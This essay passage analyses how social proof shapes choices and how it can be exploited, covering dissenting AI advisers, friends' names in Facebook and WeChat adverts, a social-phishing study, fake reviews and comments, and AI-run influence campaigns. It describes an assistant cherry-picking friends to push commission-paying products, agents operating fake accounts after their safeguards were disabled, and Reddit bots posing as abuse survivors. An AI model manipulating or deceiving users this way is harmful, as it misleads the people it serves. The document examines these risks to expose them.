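Asch's students made only about a quarter as many errors when one accomplice broke with the majority. A dissenting AI adviser seems to have a similar but weaker effect. In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of five, people switched to the majority's answer less often when one adviser dissented. The rate fell from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating. The fall from 88% to 74% for income was not statistically significant. Advisers probably disagreed more often on harder cases, so the dissent may not have caused the whole difference.

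The dissenter nevertheless seems to have influenced people by more than the loss of one vote would explain. If advisers are equally accurate and err independently, a 4–1 vote provides the same evidence as a 3–0 vote, because the dissenter cancels one member of the majority. Yet in all three tasks, people switched less often after a 4–1 vote than after a 3–0 vote, by 10 to 21 percentage points. This comparison is between different groups of about 30 people, and Tsuchiya and Baba did not test it. The extra caution can also be reasonable, since disagreement among advisers that usually make the same errors suggests that the case is difficult.

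Dissent made people more cautious about good advice as well as bad. When participants predicting reoffending initially disagreed with a unanimous panel of five, their final answer was right 67% of the time. With one dissenter on the panel, that fell to 37%, largely because people more often kept a wrong answer when the majority was right.

A designer who wants to protect users should therefore show disagreements that really occurred and the reasons for them, rather than add a dissenter for balance. Simply telling a model to disagree is unlikely to expose its mistakes. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Supplying documents that contained evidence against the verdict overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the test, and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

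Someone who wants to mislead people can use the same effects. A seller could consult five agents and hide the one that advised against its product, so that the advice looks unanimous. Someone who wanted to discredit sound advice could add an agent that doubts it. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, Yuu took part as someone else the persuader was trying to convince, not as an expert. When Yuu remained unconvinced, people's attitudes to healthy eating improved by 0.36 points less than when they talked to the persuader alone.

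## What access to a user's social graph adds

Most of the people and agents in the experiments so far were strangers to the participants. An assistant with access to a user's social graph can instead mention someone the user knows. The woman choosing a health insurance plan might read that Priya, who sits two desks away at work, picked the high-deductible plan.

A persuader can use the social graph for both prediction and influence. Friends tend to be alike, so their choices indicate what a user probably wants, even if she never hears about those choices. Seeing a friend's name can also change what she does.

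### Telling prediction from influence

Connected people tend to be alike, which sociologists call homophily. *Social Influence in Social Advertising* (Bakshy, Eckles and colleagues, 2012) lists several causes: people choose friends who resemble them, mostly meet people in similar circumstances, live through the same local events, and grow more alike by influencing one another. *Yahtzee*, a paper on matching Facebook users to voting records, notes that friends also tend to be alike in whether they vote, and that homophily and influence could each explain some of this.

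Suppose runners click on an advert for running shoes 4% of the time and everyone else clicks 1% of the time. Runners make up 80% of people who have a friend who likes the brand and 20% of people who don't. People with such a friend will click 3.4% of the time (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1), and people without one 1.6% of the time. An advertiser who compared the two groups might conclude that friends double the click rate, even though nobody saw a friend's name.

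Comparing runners only with other runners would solve the problem here, but researchers seldom know every trait that friends share. Random assignment works even without that knowledge. The platform takes people who have a friend who likes the brand and shows the friend's name to a random half of them. Apart from chance, both halves contain the same share of runners, so a difference in clicks must come from the name. If people who see the name click 3.7% of the time and the others 3.4%, influence has raised clicks by about 9%. The remaining gap, between 3.4% and 1.6%, arises because having a friend who likes the brand predicts a person's own interest in it.

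Bakshy and colleagues, who all worked at Facebook, found both effects in their data. Among users who saw exactly one friend's name on an advert, those with three friends who liked the page clicked more often than those with one. The advert did not name the other two friends, so it could not have passed on their influence. Homophily is one explanation, but the difference could also arise because popular pages have more fans among anyone's friends, and because Facebook chose adverts partly by predicting who would click on them.

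### A friend's name on an advert

In 2011, Bakshy and colleagues randomly varied how many friends Facebook named in "sponsored stories", paid versions of the notice that a friend had liked a page. The analysis covered 23 million users. When two of a user's friends liked the page, naming both instead of one raised clicks by 10.3% (for example, from a click rate of 1% to about 1.1%). When three friends liked it, naming a second raised clicks by 8.0%, and naming the third had a similar effect.

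Extra names also made the advert slightly taller, which may have drawn attention to it. A second experiment, with 5.7 million users, changed only a line of small grey text under the advert, which gave either one friend's name or the total number of people who liked the page. Compared with the total, the friend's name raised clicks by 3.8% to 5.4% and new likes for the page by 9.6% to 11.6%, depending on how many of the user's friends already liked it. An assistant has a similar choice between saying "thousands of people use this" and "Priya uses this".

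The name of a close friend had a larger effect. Bakshy and colleagues measured closeness, or tie strength, by the share of a user's comments and messages that went to the friend over 90 days. The relative increase in clicks was 8.3 percentage points higher for a friend who received 4.5% of them, which is a closer tie than 90% of those in the study, than for a friend who received none. The margin of error is wide, from 1.4 to 16 points. The researchers could not control which pages a user's friends liked, so users with a close friend to name may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even when Facebook hid the name, people clicked more often on adverts for pages that close friends liked, which is consistent with homophily.

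Huang, Aral and colleagues (2020), in *Social Advertising Effectiveness Across Products*, ran a similar experiment on the Chinese social network WeChat over three weeks from December 2015. The experiment included more than 37 million users, but the estimates use only the 4.9 million who had a friend who liked the advert, because WeChat showed only real likes. WeChat randomly showed these users the advert with no likes, with one friend's like, or with the likes of all the friends who had liked it.

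One friend's like on a WeChat advert raised clicks by 34% on average, although Huang and colleagues also report 16% from a model with more control variables. Both figures are well above the 4% to 5% on Facebook, partly because the WeChat adverts without a like showed no sign of popularity.

The effect of a like varied widely across the 71 products. It significantly raised clicks for 39 and made no detectable difference for the other 32. Clicks rose by 84% for food adverts, 18% for financial services and 12% for mobile games, but showed no clear rise for credit cards. Four economics students classified 22 of the products as status goods, meaning that owning them signals social status. A like multiplied clicks by a factor about 15% larger for these goods than for the other 49.

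Huang and colleagues also expected a friend's like to matter more for products that people can judge only by using them, since the friend's experience should then be most informative. They found no such difference and concluded that informational influence is a weak driver of the effect. The experiment is a poor test of that idea, because a friend who liked an advert may have enjoyed the photograph and never bought the product. Even someone who has had an insurance plan for a year can't convey what they know about it through a like.

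As on Facebook, close friends had more influence. If the friend and the user had messaged in the previous month, the effect of a like was 29% stronger for status goods and 16% stronger for other goods. For example, if a distant friend's like multiplied clicks on a status good by 1.2, a close friend's would multiply them by about 1.55. A friend's popularity, measured by their number of WeChat contacts, mattered less. A friend one standard deviation more popular relative to the user had 4.7% more influence for status goods and 2.6% more for other goods.

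*Do More Likes Lead to More Clicks?* (Huang and Lin) examines the effect of showing additional likes, apparently using data from the same experiment. A summary from HKUST (2025), the Hong Kong university where Lin works, gives the main results. Showing one like on an advert, rather than none, raised the click rate by nearly one percentage point and the like rate by a similar amount. Showing more likes led people to add their own but not to click more often.

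The proposed explanation is that people may like an advert to fit in, because friends can see a like but not a click. Users who suspect that earlier likes were also given to fit in have less reason to treat them as evidence. However, extra likes did raise clicks on adverts for lesser-known brands, because users had little other information about them.

In Huang and colleagues' data, adverts that displayed every available like showed an average of 1.7 likes, so the experiment mostly tested the effect of a second like. On Facebook, a second name did raise clicks, by about 10%. That experiment had many more users, so it could detect smaller changes, and its extra names took up more space. A choice someone makes after a private conversation with an assistant is more like a click than a like, so the first friend an assistant names probably matters most.

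### Friends' faces on election day

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested whether seeing friends' faces could get people to vote, which takes more time than clicking on an advert. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million Facebook users saw a message that encouraged them to vote, with a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button and a count of users who had pressed it. The message also showed up to six photos of friends who had pressed the button. Another 611,000 users saw the same message without the friends' photos, and 613,000 saw no message.

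Of those who saw friends, 20.0% pressed the button, compared with 18.0% of those who saw only the message. Seeing friends raised use of the link to find a polling place by only 0.26 percentage points. Friends can see who presses the button, but not who uses the link. Public voting records for 6.3 million users, a better measure of what people did, showed that turnout was 0.39 points higher among those who saw friends than in either of the other groups. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The message alone had no measurable effect on turnout.

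The message also affected the friends of people who received it. A user's chance of voting rose by about 0.22 percentage points for each close friend who received the version with faces, while more distant friends had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. Much of this indirect effect may have come from friends talking in person, which an assistant could prompt but not control.

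*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeat of the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, which tested two parts of the message separately and together. Some users saw a banner at the top of the page that included friends who had voted. Others saw stories in their feed that only reported that particular friends had voted, and most users saw both. The banner and stories together raised turnout by about 0.24 points. Neither had a statistically significant effect alone, and the estimate for the stories was only 0.10 points. The stories were mixed in with everything else in the feed and had no link to a polling place. The experiment did not include a banner without friends, so it can't confirm that faces made the difference in 2010.

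### Emails that seem to come from a friend

The largest effect of a friend's name comes from *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), an experiment on fraud. Researchers at Indiana University gathered tens of thousands of friendships from public pages on social networking sites. In 2005 they emailed students aged 18 to 24 a link to a site that asked for their university password. 72% of the students entered a valid password when the email appeared to come from a friend (349 of 487), compared with 16% when it came from an invented person with a university address (15 of 94; both counts from Hoffman, 2007).

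The students could have spotted the trick, for example from a web address that clearly did not belong to the university. Afterwards the researchers opened a blog for comments, which received 440 posts in three days. No commenter admitted to falling for the email, although hundreds of students had. Surveys that rely on victims to report this kind of fraud will therefore tend to underestimate how common it is.

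These figures measure trust in a sender more than social proof, because the email relied on appearing to come from a friend, not on anything the friend had chosen. They can't be compared with the increase in clicks on an advert. The students were also young, and the researchers picked people who had disclosed a lot about themselves online. But the experiment shows how much less cautious a familiar name can make people, and how little information a stranger needs to exploit that. The researchers used ordinary scripts to collect data on who was friends with whom, and an AI agent could now write each email as well.

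### Three friends out of two hundred

An assistant doesn't have to forge anything to misuse a social graph. Suppose 3% of people use a certain meal-kit service, and a user has 200 friends who each decided independently whether to use it. On average six of them will be customers. The chance that at least three are is 1 minus the chances of none, one and two:

1 − 0.97²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.03 × 0.97¹⁹⁹ − 19,900 × 0.03² × 0.97¹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.94

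Suppose 3% of people use a service, and a user's 200 friends are a random sample of the population. An assistant that can see the user's social graph could then truthfully tell 94% of such users that three of their friends use the service, even though 97% of people don't. If ten rival services each had 3% of the market, the assistant could find three friends who use each of about nine of them, on average, and recommend whichever of those services paid the highest commission.

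If an assistant can search a user's friends for customers of a service, telling her that three friends use it is weak evidence that the service is good. Suppose a good service attracts 6% of people and a poor one 3%. Among 200 friends, the assistant could find at least three customers 99.96% of the time for the good service and 94% of the time for the poor one. Hearing that three friends use a service should therefore multiply the user's odds that it is the good one by only 1.06. If the assistant had instead picked three friends at random before checking, and all three turned out to be customers, the odds would rise by a factor of 8 (0.06³/0.03³). The user reads the same sentence in both cases. She could tell them apart if the assistant also reported that six of her 200 friends use the service, which is the number expected by chance for a service with 3% of the market.

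The chance of finding three customers among a user's friends depends on how many friends the user has. It is 83% with 149 friends, the average in Bond and colleagues' experiment, and 19% with 50. Homophily also lowers the chance. If 5% of friends are customers in half of all users' circles and 1% in the other half, the average is still 3%, but the assistant can name three friends who are customers for only 66% of users. Most of these users belong to the circles where the service is popular, so they are also the most likely to want it.

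Homophily also affects the value of an honest report. A friend with similar tastes is a better guide to whether the user will enjoy a meal kit than a random customer is. But three friends who are alike and eat at each other's houses provide less information than three independent sources would. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their opinions are worth only 1.5 independent ones.

The assistant can also choose which customers to name. If it ranks the 200 friends by closeness and six of them are customers, the closest customer will be about 29th on average (201/7), whereas one picked at random would be about 100th. Users in the 2010 voting experiment had about ten close friends, and 26% of users with that many would have at least one close friend who is a customer. The WeChat results suggest that a friend in recent contact would have 16% to 29% more influence.

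Picking the most admired friend seems to add less influence. If friends' popularity follows a bell curve, the most popular of six customers will be about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. At the rate Huang and colleagues measured, that adds roughly 6% to the friend's influence for status goods and 3% for others. An assistant might do better with more specific information, such as whose cooking the user admires, which a count of contacts can't show. In each case the user would hear only about the friend who suits the assistant's purpose, and not about a closer friend who had cancelled.

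### What Google's and Meta's assistants can see

To use friends' choices as social proof, an assistant must know who a user's friends are and what they have chosen. In January 2026, Google began letting American users of its Gemini assistant connect it to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) writes that users choose which of these apps to link. Fortune (2026) reports that the feature is off by default, and that Gemini uses the connected apps only when it determines that they would help. According to Google's *Building Personal Intelligence*, the feature will also come to AI Mode in Search. None of these apps is a list of friends, but an inbox shows whom someone writes to and how often, which is close to how Bakshy and colleagues measured tie strength.

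Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has a much fuller social graph. Its chatbot, Meta AI, can join group chats, where it read only the messages that called on it, according to Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023). Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes a memory that stores details from one-to-one conversations with the chatbot but not from group chats. The digital-rights group EFF has rejected a viral post's claim that Meta's AI tools can read people's private WhatsApp conversations unless they turn on a privacy setting.

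In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that people's conversations with its AI would help determine what they see on its apps. In its example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may see hiking groups, adverts for boots and friends' posts about trails. The chatbot in this example never mentions a friend, but Meta's recommendation system uses the conversation to decide which friends' posts to show. The user may therefore get the impression that many of their friends have taken up hiking.

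In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can send emails and look for deals once the user authorises it. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that a separate agent called Sentinel helps stop Muse from doing anything online that the user hasn't approved. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) says Muse can also order groceries and phone customer service.

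By late November, Muse had reached Instagram. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* that the app prompts people to use Muse to sort through their saved posts. TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* describes it planning trips and meals in direct messages, based on the user's activity. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reports concern about what the agent may remember about users' friends, family and contacts, who may not have agreed to this. These reports place Muse alongside people's conversations with their friends, but they do not establish that it uses friends' choices to persuade anyone.

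### What a model can learn from a public profile

An assistant that can browse the web may not need special access to a user's accounts to infer personal traits. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, the usernames of 1,384 people on X and asked them to infer each person's age group, gender, social class and political orientation. The people had reported these traits in a 2018 survey. Both models were right more than half the time on every trait, except for o3 on political orientation.

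That is better than guessing at random among three or four categories, but some categories were very broad. "Adult" covered everyone from 25 to 64, and "moderate" included people who were somewhat liberal or somewhat conservative, so always guessing the most common category could also score well.

The researchers tried to find out how much the list of accounts a person follows helps models profile that person. They created 48 artificial accounts and had half follow 25 others, such as news outlets, commentators and musicians. X suspended 21 of them, which left too few for a statistical test. On the remaining 27, the two OpenAI models tended to do better when the account followed others, especially at guessing age and gender. But following a musician is different from having a friend, and the models often seemed to rely on names and profile pictures. The experiment shows that models can profile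 strangers cheaply, but it is only weak evidence that knowing their connections helps.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that placed a bot among a person's contacts. In late 2024, 1,265 people rated how strongly they believed true and false political statements, and could change their ratings after seeing other responses. The control group saw responses from three other participants, while the rest saw responses from two participants and a bot built on GPT-4o-mini. The bot knew whether the statement was true and adapted its argument to the news sources and style the person was likely to prefer. Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and by 0.10 without it.

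After each round, participants chose three accounts to follow. About 70% of those who had a bot followed it at least once. The group with the bot also appeared to follow more accurate people, but the comparison is biased in its favour. Proma and colleagues dropped the most accurate account each person followed and averaged the rest. This removed the most accurate of three humans in the control group, but when someone followed the bot, it removed the bot and kept both humans. The group with the bot would therefore look better even if the bot had no effect on which people they followed.

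The other participants were strangers, and the bots used no information about anyone's friends. Every bot was personalised, so the experiment also can't separate the benefit of personalisation from that of a well-informed argument. It does show that people will keep following a bot. About half of the participants who had a bot correctly reported afterwards that they had interacted with one.

### Could an assistant combine these steps?

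An AI agent would have to complete a series of steps to exploit a user's friendships. The table lists the closest evidence for each step and the questions it leaves unanswered.

| Step | Closest evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who the user's friends are | *Social Phishing*: researchers gathered tens of thousands of friendships from public pages | How much of this an assistant may use, and whether users notice |
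| Predict what the user wants from friends' choices | Bakshy and colleagues: people click more when more of their friends like a page | How much this adds to what users tell an assistant themselves |
| Find friends who chose the product | The calculation for 200 friends | Whether the assistant can see purchases, which are often private |
| Pick the most persuasive friend | Bakshy and colleagues and Huang and colleagues: closer friends have more influence | Whether this holds when researchers choose the friend at random |
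| Mention the friend in conversation | Cues on adverts and voting messages only | Whether a conversation makes the cue stronger or weaker |
| Get the user to act | Bond and colleagues: turnout rose by 0.39 points | Purchases, contracts and other costly choices |

None of these experiments tested the whole sequence on real users, and their results can't simply be combined. If someone already wants running shoes, a system might predict her purchase well, but naming a friend who runs would change little. The most profitable people to target are those whom a friend's name would sway. They may not be the people most likely to buy, so finding them requires randomly varying whether the name is shown.

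There are reasons to doubt that the effect would be large. The 34% increase in clicks on WeChat amounted to about one percentage point, and few clicks lead to a purchase. For nearly half of the products there, a friend's like had no detectable effect. The direct and indirect effects of the 2010 voting message together came to 0.14% of the voting-age population. Personalising political arguments also made little difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Social networks have shown friends' names on adverts for more than a decade, so some users may have learned to give those names less weight.

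These experiments may also underestimate how persuasive an assistant could be. People scrolling through a feed are not looking for an advert and may not read the names on it, whereas someone who asks an assistant about insurance is waiting for the answer. An assistant can also mention a friend when the user hesitates, say that the friend had the same worry, or try a different friend if the first doesn't work. If a company rewarded its assistant for sales, the assistant could learn to do this without anyone planning it. We don't know whether this would persuade people or put them off. In laboratory studies that HKUST describes, people became less willing to click on an advert when the researchers suggested that its likes came from peer pressure.

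A friend's name also lets the user check the claim, which a phrase like "most people" does not. The woman choosing a plan can ask Priya why she picked it, what it has cost her and whether she would pick it again, but she can't do this if the assistant mentions only "three of your friends".

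## How social proof is faked at scale

The woman choosing a health insurance plan can ask Priya about hers, but she can't question several hundred strangers who reviewed a plan online. If the insurer paid for some of those reviews, she probably won't notice. Sellers were buying reviews, followers and comments in bulk long before AI could generate them.

### The trade in reviews, comments and accounts

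*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) monitored private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers from late 2019 to mid-2020, and tracked about 1,500 of the products on offer. A seller posts a picture of a product. Anyone interested buys it on Amazon and gives it five stars, and the seller then refunds the price, sometimes adding a few dollars. Because the reviewer did buy the product, the review looks like any other customer's. The refund only returns money the seller has just received, so the review costs the seller little more than one unit of stock and Amazon's fees.

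Products gained ratings and reviews while their sellers were buying fake ones, but the gain was short-lived. Amazon deleted many of the fakes, but typically after more than three months, too late to stop them from influencing shoppers. Sellers often advertise or cut prices in the same weeks, so the effect of the reviews on sales is hard to isolate. To measure it, He and colleagues used a brief period when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual, and concluded that manipulated ratings had caused a large increase in sales.

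After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for new products. This suggests that the fake reviews had mainly attracted customers to poor products. The evidence therefore mostly goes against the argument that buying reviews is a kind of advertising for good new products, which need a few reviews before anyone will try them.

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson et al., 2023) measured how much fake reviews cost shoppers. About 10,000 people in the UK browsed a site that resembled Amazon and chose one of five products at the same price. One product was inferior, one was superior and three were average. Participants who saw fake praise for the inferior product chose it more often than those who did not. The fake reviews cost shoppers an estimated loss of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. A short lesson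 about fake reviews reduced that loss by 44%.

Other customers want to influence officials. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for a campaign supporting repeal that generated more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. Their contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but mostly submitted comments under the names and addresses of people who had never agreed to comment. One 19-year-old student used software and invented identities to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality.

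A fake account costs even less than a fake comment did. Most platforms send a code to a phone number when someone signs up, and traders sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's Online Trust and Safety Index (2025) tracks their prices. Over the year to July 2025, verifying one account cost an average of $0.08 with a Russian number, $0.10 with a British one, $0.26 with an American one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. A thousand accounts with American numbers would cost about $260. Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose in the month before national elections, which suggests that political campaigns were among the buyers.

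New accounts look suspicious, so suppliers also stock old ones. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mass-produced accounts in Pakistan, most of them dormant. Meta thinks someone was storing them to sell or use once they had aged.

Rothschild (2026), in *Synthetic everything is warping America*, writes that marketers also pay networks of accounts to create a buzz about songs, films and celebrities. Recommendation algorithms respond to the activity by showing the song to more people, and some of them like it, so part of the attention becomes real. The marketers are buying the kind of early lead that songs in the artificial music market got by chance.

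### How fakes weaken honest reviews

Fake reviews also reduce the value of honest ones. In the restaurant example, an honest recommendation of A made the odds that A is better 2.33 times as high. Suppose half the people who post about the two restaurants work for A's owner and praise A regardless of the food. The rest are honest and right 70% of the time, and readers can't tell the two groups apart.

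If A is better, the chance that any one post favours A is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If B is better, that chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. A post in favour of A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31.

After one endorsement, a visitor who knows about the fakes should be 57% confident in A. After three, that visitor should be 69% confident, while one who doesn't know will be 93% confident. It would take ten endorsements to justify 93% confidence. Although only half of the posts come from the owner's staff, it takes about three posts to provide as much evidence as one honest recommendation.

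Criticism of A remains equally strong evidence in this example. Only honest people recommend B, so a post in favour of B still multiplies the odds on B by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33. That would change if A's owner also paid for attacks on A that readers could easily dismiss, or if B's owner started buying praise.

Owners usually buy reviews in batches, which makes agreement worth even less. Suppose the visitor thinks it equally likely that A's owner bought all of the posts or none of them. Three posts in favour of A then multiply the odds by

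(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7³) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3³) ≈ 1.31

which is no more than a single post would. Ten out of ten in favour multiply the odds by only 1.03, because ten honest people would rarely all agree and a bulk purchase explains their unanimity much better. If seven people favoured A and three favoured B, the visitor could rule out a bulk purchase and be 97% confident in A. After ten out of ten, she should be 51% confident. A careful buyer will therefore pay for a few lukewarm reviews as well.

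Fake reviews also hurt honest businesses. If readers discount all praise, a good new restaurant that buys no reviews gets little credit for its real ones. Its owner then has a reason to buy fake reviews too. Once the restaurant and its competitor are both buying them, neither has an advantage and visitors know less than before.

### What AI changed

The student's 7.7 million comments show that faking comments in large numbers was possible without a language model. Making them look like the work of different people was harder. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that older bots repeated themselves and were poor at conversation, while human operators wrote plausible posts but were slow and expensive. Neither could easily pass for many ordinary people over a long period.

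Language models can fake social proof cheaply, because one person can supervise accounts that would once have needed an office full of writers. A model can make the same point in a hundred different styles, so that a search for copied text finds nothing. It can keep an invented person consistent for months by using a file of notes about their job, town and opinions. It can also reply within seconds when a real user objects, in that user's language.

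In the first half of 2026, Meta removed a Russian network that used invented analysts and journalists with AI-generated portraits, biographies and research articles. The same faces also spoke to the camera in videos. Every covert influence network described in Meta's report used generative AI in some way. The company used to consider AI content an occasional tactic of the best-funded groups, but now considers it close to standard.

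Covert influence campaigns can use AI to improve their posts or to publish more. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the company Two Six Technologies, found that covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X posted about half as much in 2026 as in 2024, and probably used AI to improve their posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different state-backed campaign published more articles when it adopted AI, and that a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

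Manipulators can also fake a consensus using real people and real comments. Olejnik and colleagues mention "cyborg propaganda", in which people post centrally prepared AI text from their own accounts, so the names, posting histories and friends are genuine. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey of this research by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes attacks that insert selected comments by real users beneath a news item. These attacks aim to mislead misinformation-detection software, but the same comments could also give human readers a false idea of public opinion.

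### Accounts run by AI agents

In most of these cases, people still ran the accounts and used AI to generate the posts. On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported campaigns in which AI agents also opened the accounts and coordinated the posts (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). Citing unnamed US officials and security researchers, the article attributed the campaigns to the Chinese and Iranian states and two private Israeli firms.

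The operators had downloaded open Chinese AI models, which run on private hardware, so no company could shut them off. In most cases they had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. They then ran hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The people who described the campaigns to the Times called them crude.

The Times identified one of the Israeli firms as IntelEye, which former employees of the spyware company NSO Group founded in Tel Aviv in 2023. A US official said its agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

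IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, disputed this. He told the Times that the company does not run influence campaigns and had been testing how people could misuse poorly protected models, to get better at detecting misuse. According to The Jerusalem Post's (2026) summary of his account, IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement but were not very successful.

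Both sides have reasons to slant the story. A company accused of manipulation benefits from describing its work as a small, failed test, and nobody can question officials who remain anonymous. Posting on both sides of an argument would fit either a test or an attempt to inflame the argument. Even if the purpose was research, the comments appeared under real posts during an election campaign. Sellek's figures also show that the price of an account can be misleading. If nine in ten don't work, each working account costs ten times what the seller charges.

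Meta's report gives a more modest picture of what may be the same Iranian operation. The Times describes accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, spread anti-Republican memes and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta removed a network of 35 accounts from Iran that did the same things and had about 79,400 followers, but it mentions AI only as the source of some of the content. The Times's sources may have known more about how the accounts worked, or the two reports may describe different parts of a larger campaign.

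The Times also quotes Meta's statement that AI is now part of systems that distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but Meta's sentence continues "per unit of output". A small team supervising software that produces a million comments would fit that description, even if people made every important decision. Elsewhere in the report, Meta says it has not yet seen such groups use autonomous agents extensively at scale.

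The clearest example of manufactured agreement in Meta's report is a commercial network based in Israel that apparently worked for several clients. It ran pages that posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists in countries from France to Togo. Clusters of automated accounts then used an AI service to write relevant comments under the pages' posts, a method the operators called "Mother-Child". A visitor to a "mother" page would see a lively discussion, and the platform's ranking system would register a popular post, although the same people controlled both the page and its commenters.

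The table shows the size and reach of five networks that Meta removed. Follower figures for pages and for Instagram accounts may count some people twice.

| Network's origin and main audience | Accounts and pages removed | Followers | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, several countries | 1,263 | 32,500 (pages), 248,000 (Instagram) | Automated comments |
| Iran, Azerbaijan | 118 | 23,600 (pages), 77,200 (Instagram) | Images and videos |
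| Iran, United States | 35 | 79,400 (Instagram) | Some of the content |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, Europe and the US | 88 | 500 (Instagram) | Articles |
| Russia, mainly France | 24 | 200 (pages), 200 (Instagram) | Portraits, videos, biographies, research |

The Russian network in the last row, the one with the talking portraits, also invented a think tank, an index of how independent each country was, and research papers by fictitious scholars. It spent about $6,400 on adverts but had only a few hundred followers, so elaborate personas don't guarantee an audience, at least on Meta's platforms. The larger follower counts are hard to interpret because some followers may also be fake, and real followers don't necessarily believe what a page says. Meta can also describe only the networks it caught, which were probably less careful than those it missed.

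### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers rarely see how real users respond to AI accounts, because the people who run such accounts don't publish their results. In one exception, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, Reddit's debating forum, from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling the forum's users or moderators. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments.

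Each post received one of three kinds of AI reply. The first was a plain argument from a language model. For the second, another model studied the poster's history, guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, and used these guesses to personalise the argument. The third came from a model trained on comments that had succeeded in the forum. The researchers read the replies before they went online. They then counted how often the poster awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed mind.

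According to the team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, plain replies 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%. Human commenters in the forum earned one about 3% of the time. Personalisation made almost no difference. Hackenburg and colleagues later found much the same in their study of political conversations.

The gap between the AI accounts and people is less reliable, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI and human commenters. The human average also includes hasty remarks and late replies that the poster may never have read, whereas every AI comment was a deliberate attempt to persuade. The result does show that AI accounts could take part in a debate forum for months, and often persuade people, without the community realising.

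Many of the comments cited invented personal experience. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape survivor, a counsellor who worked with abuse victims and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Such a claim is social proof from a single invented person. A reader who believes that a Black man wrote the criticism of the movement thinks that at least one person with a personal stake in the issue holds that view. The experiment did not randomly vary whether a comment included such a claim, so it can't show how much these claims contributed.

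The moderators learned about the experiment only when it was over, and made it public in April 2025. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its users had come to talk to people. None of them had agreed to take part, although the researchers told the model in its instructions that they had. The team argued that it could not have tested the danger realistically if participants had known about the experiment, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Critics replied that earlier studies had measured AI persuasion with volunteers or with copies of old forum posts.

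The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as fully as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Afterwards, the university formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The researchers decided not to publish, so the figures come from a draft that was never peer reviewed.

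### Fake election polls

By inventing a table of percentages and calling it a poll, one person can fake the opinions of hundreds, while a fake account adds only one voice. In the summer of 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies published two polls of American elections, then admitted in August that both were false. One had put Francesca Hong 23 percentage points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point. The other gave Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, a lead of nearly 12 points over Nithya Raman. Rothschild reports that Bass cited the poll as a sign of momentum and deleted her post when the truth came out. A 21-year-old recent graduate was behind the firm and called it a social experiment.

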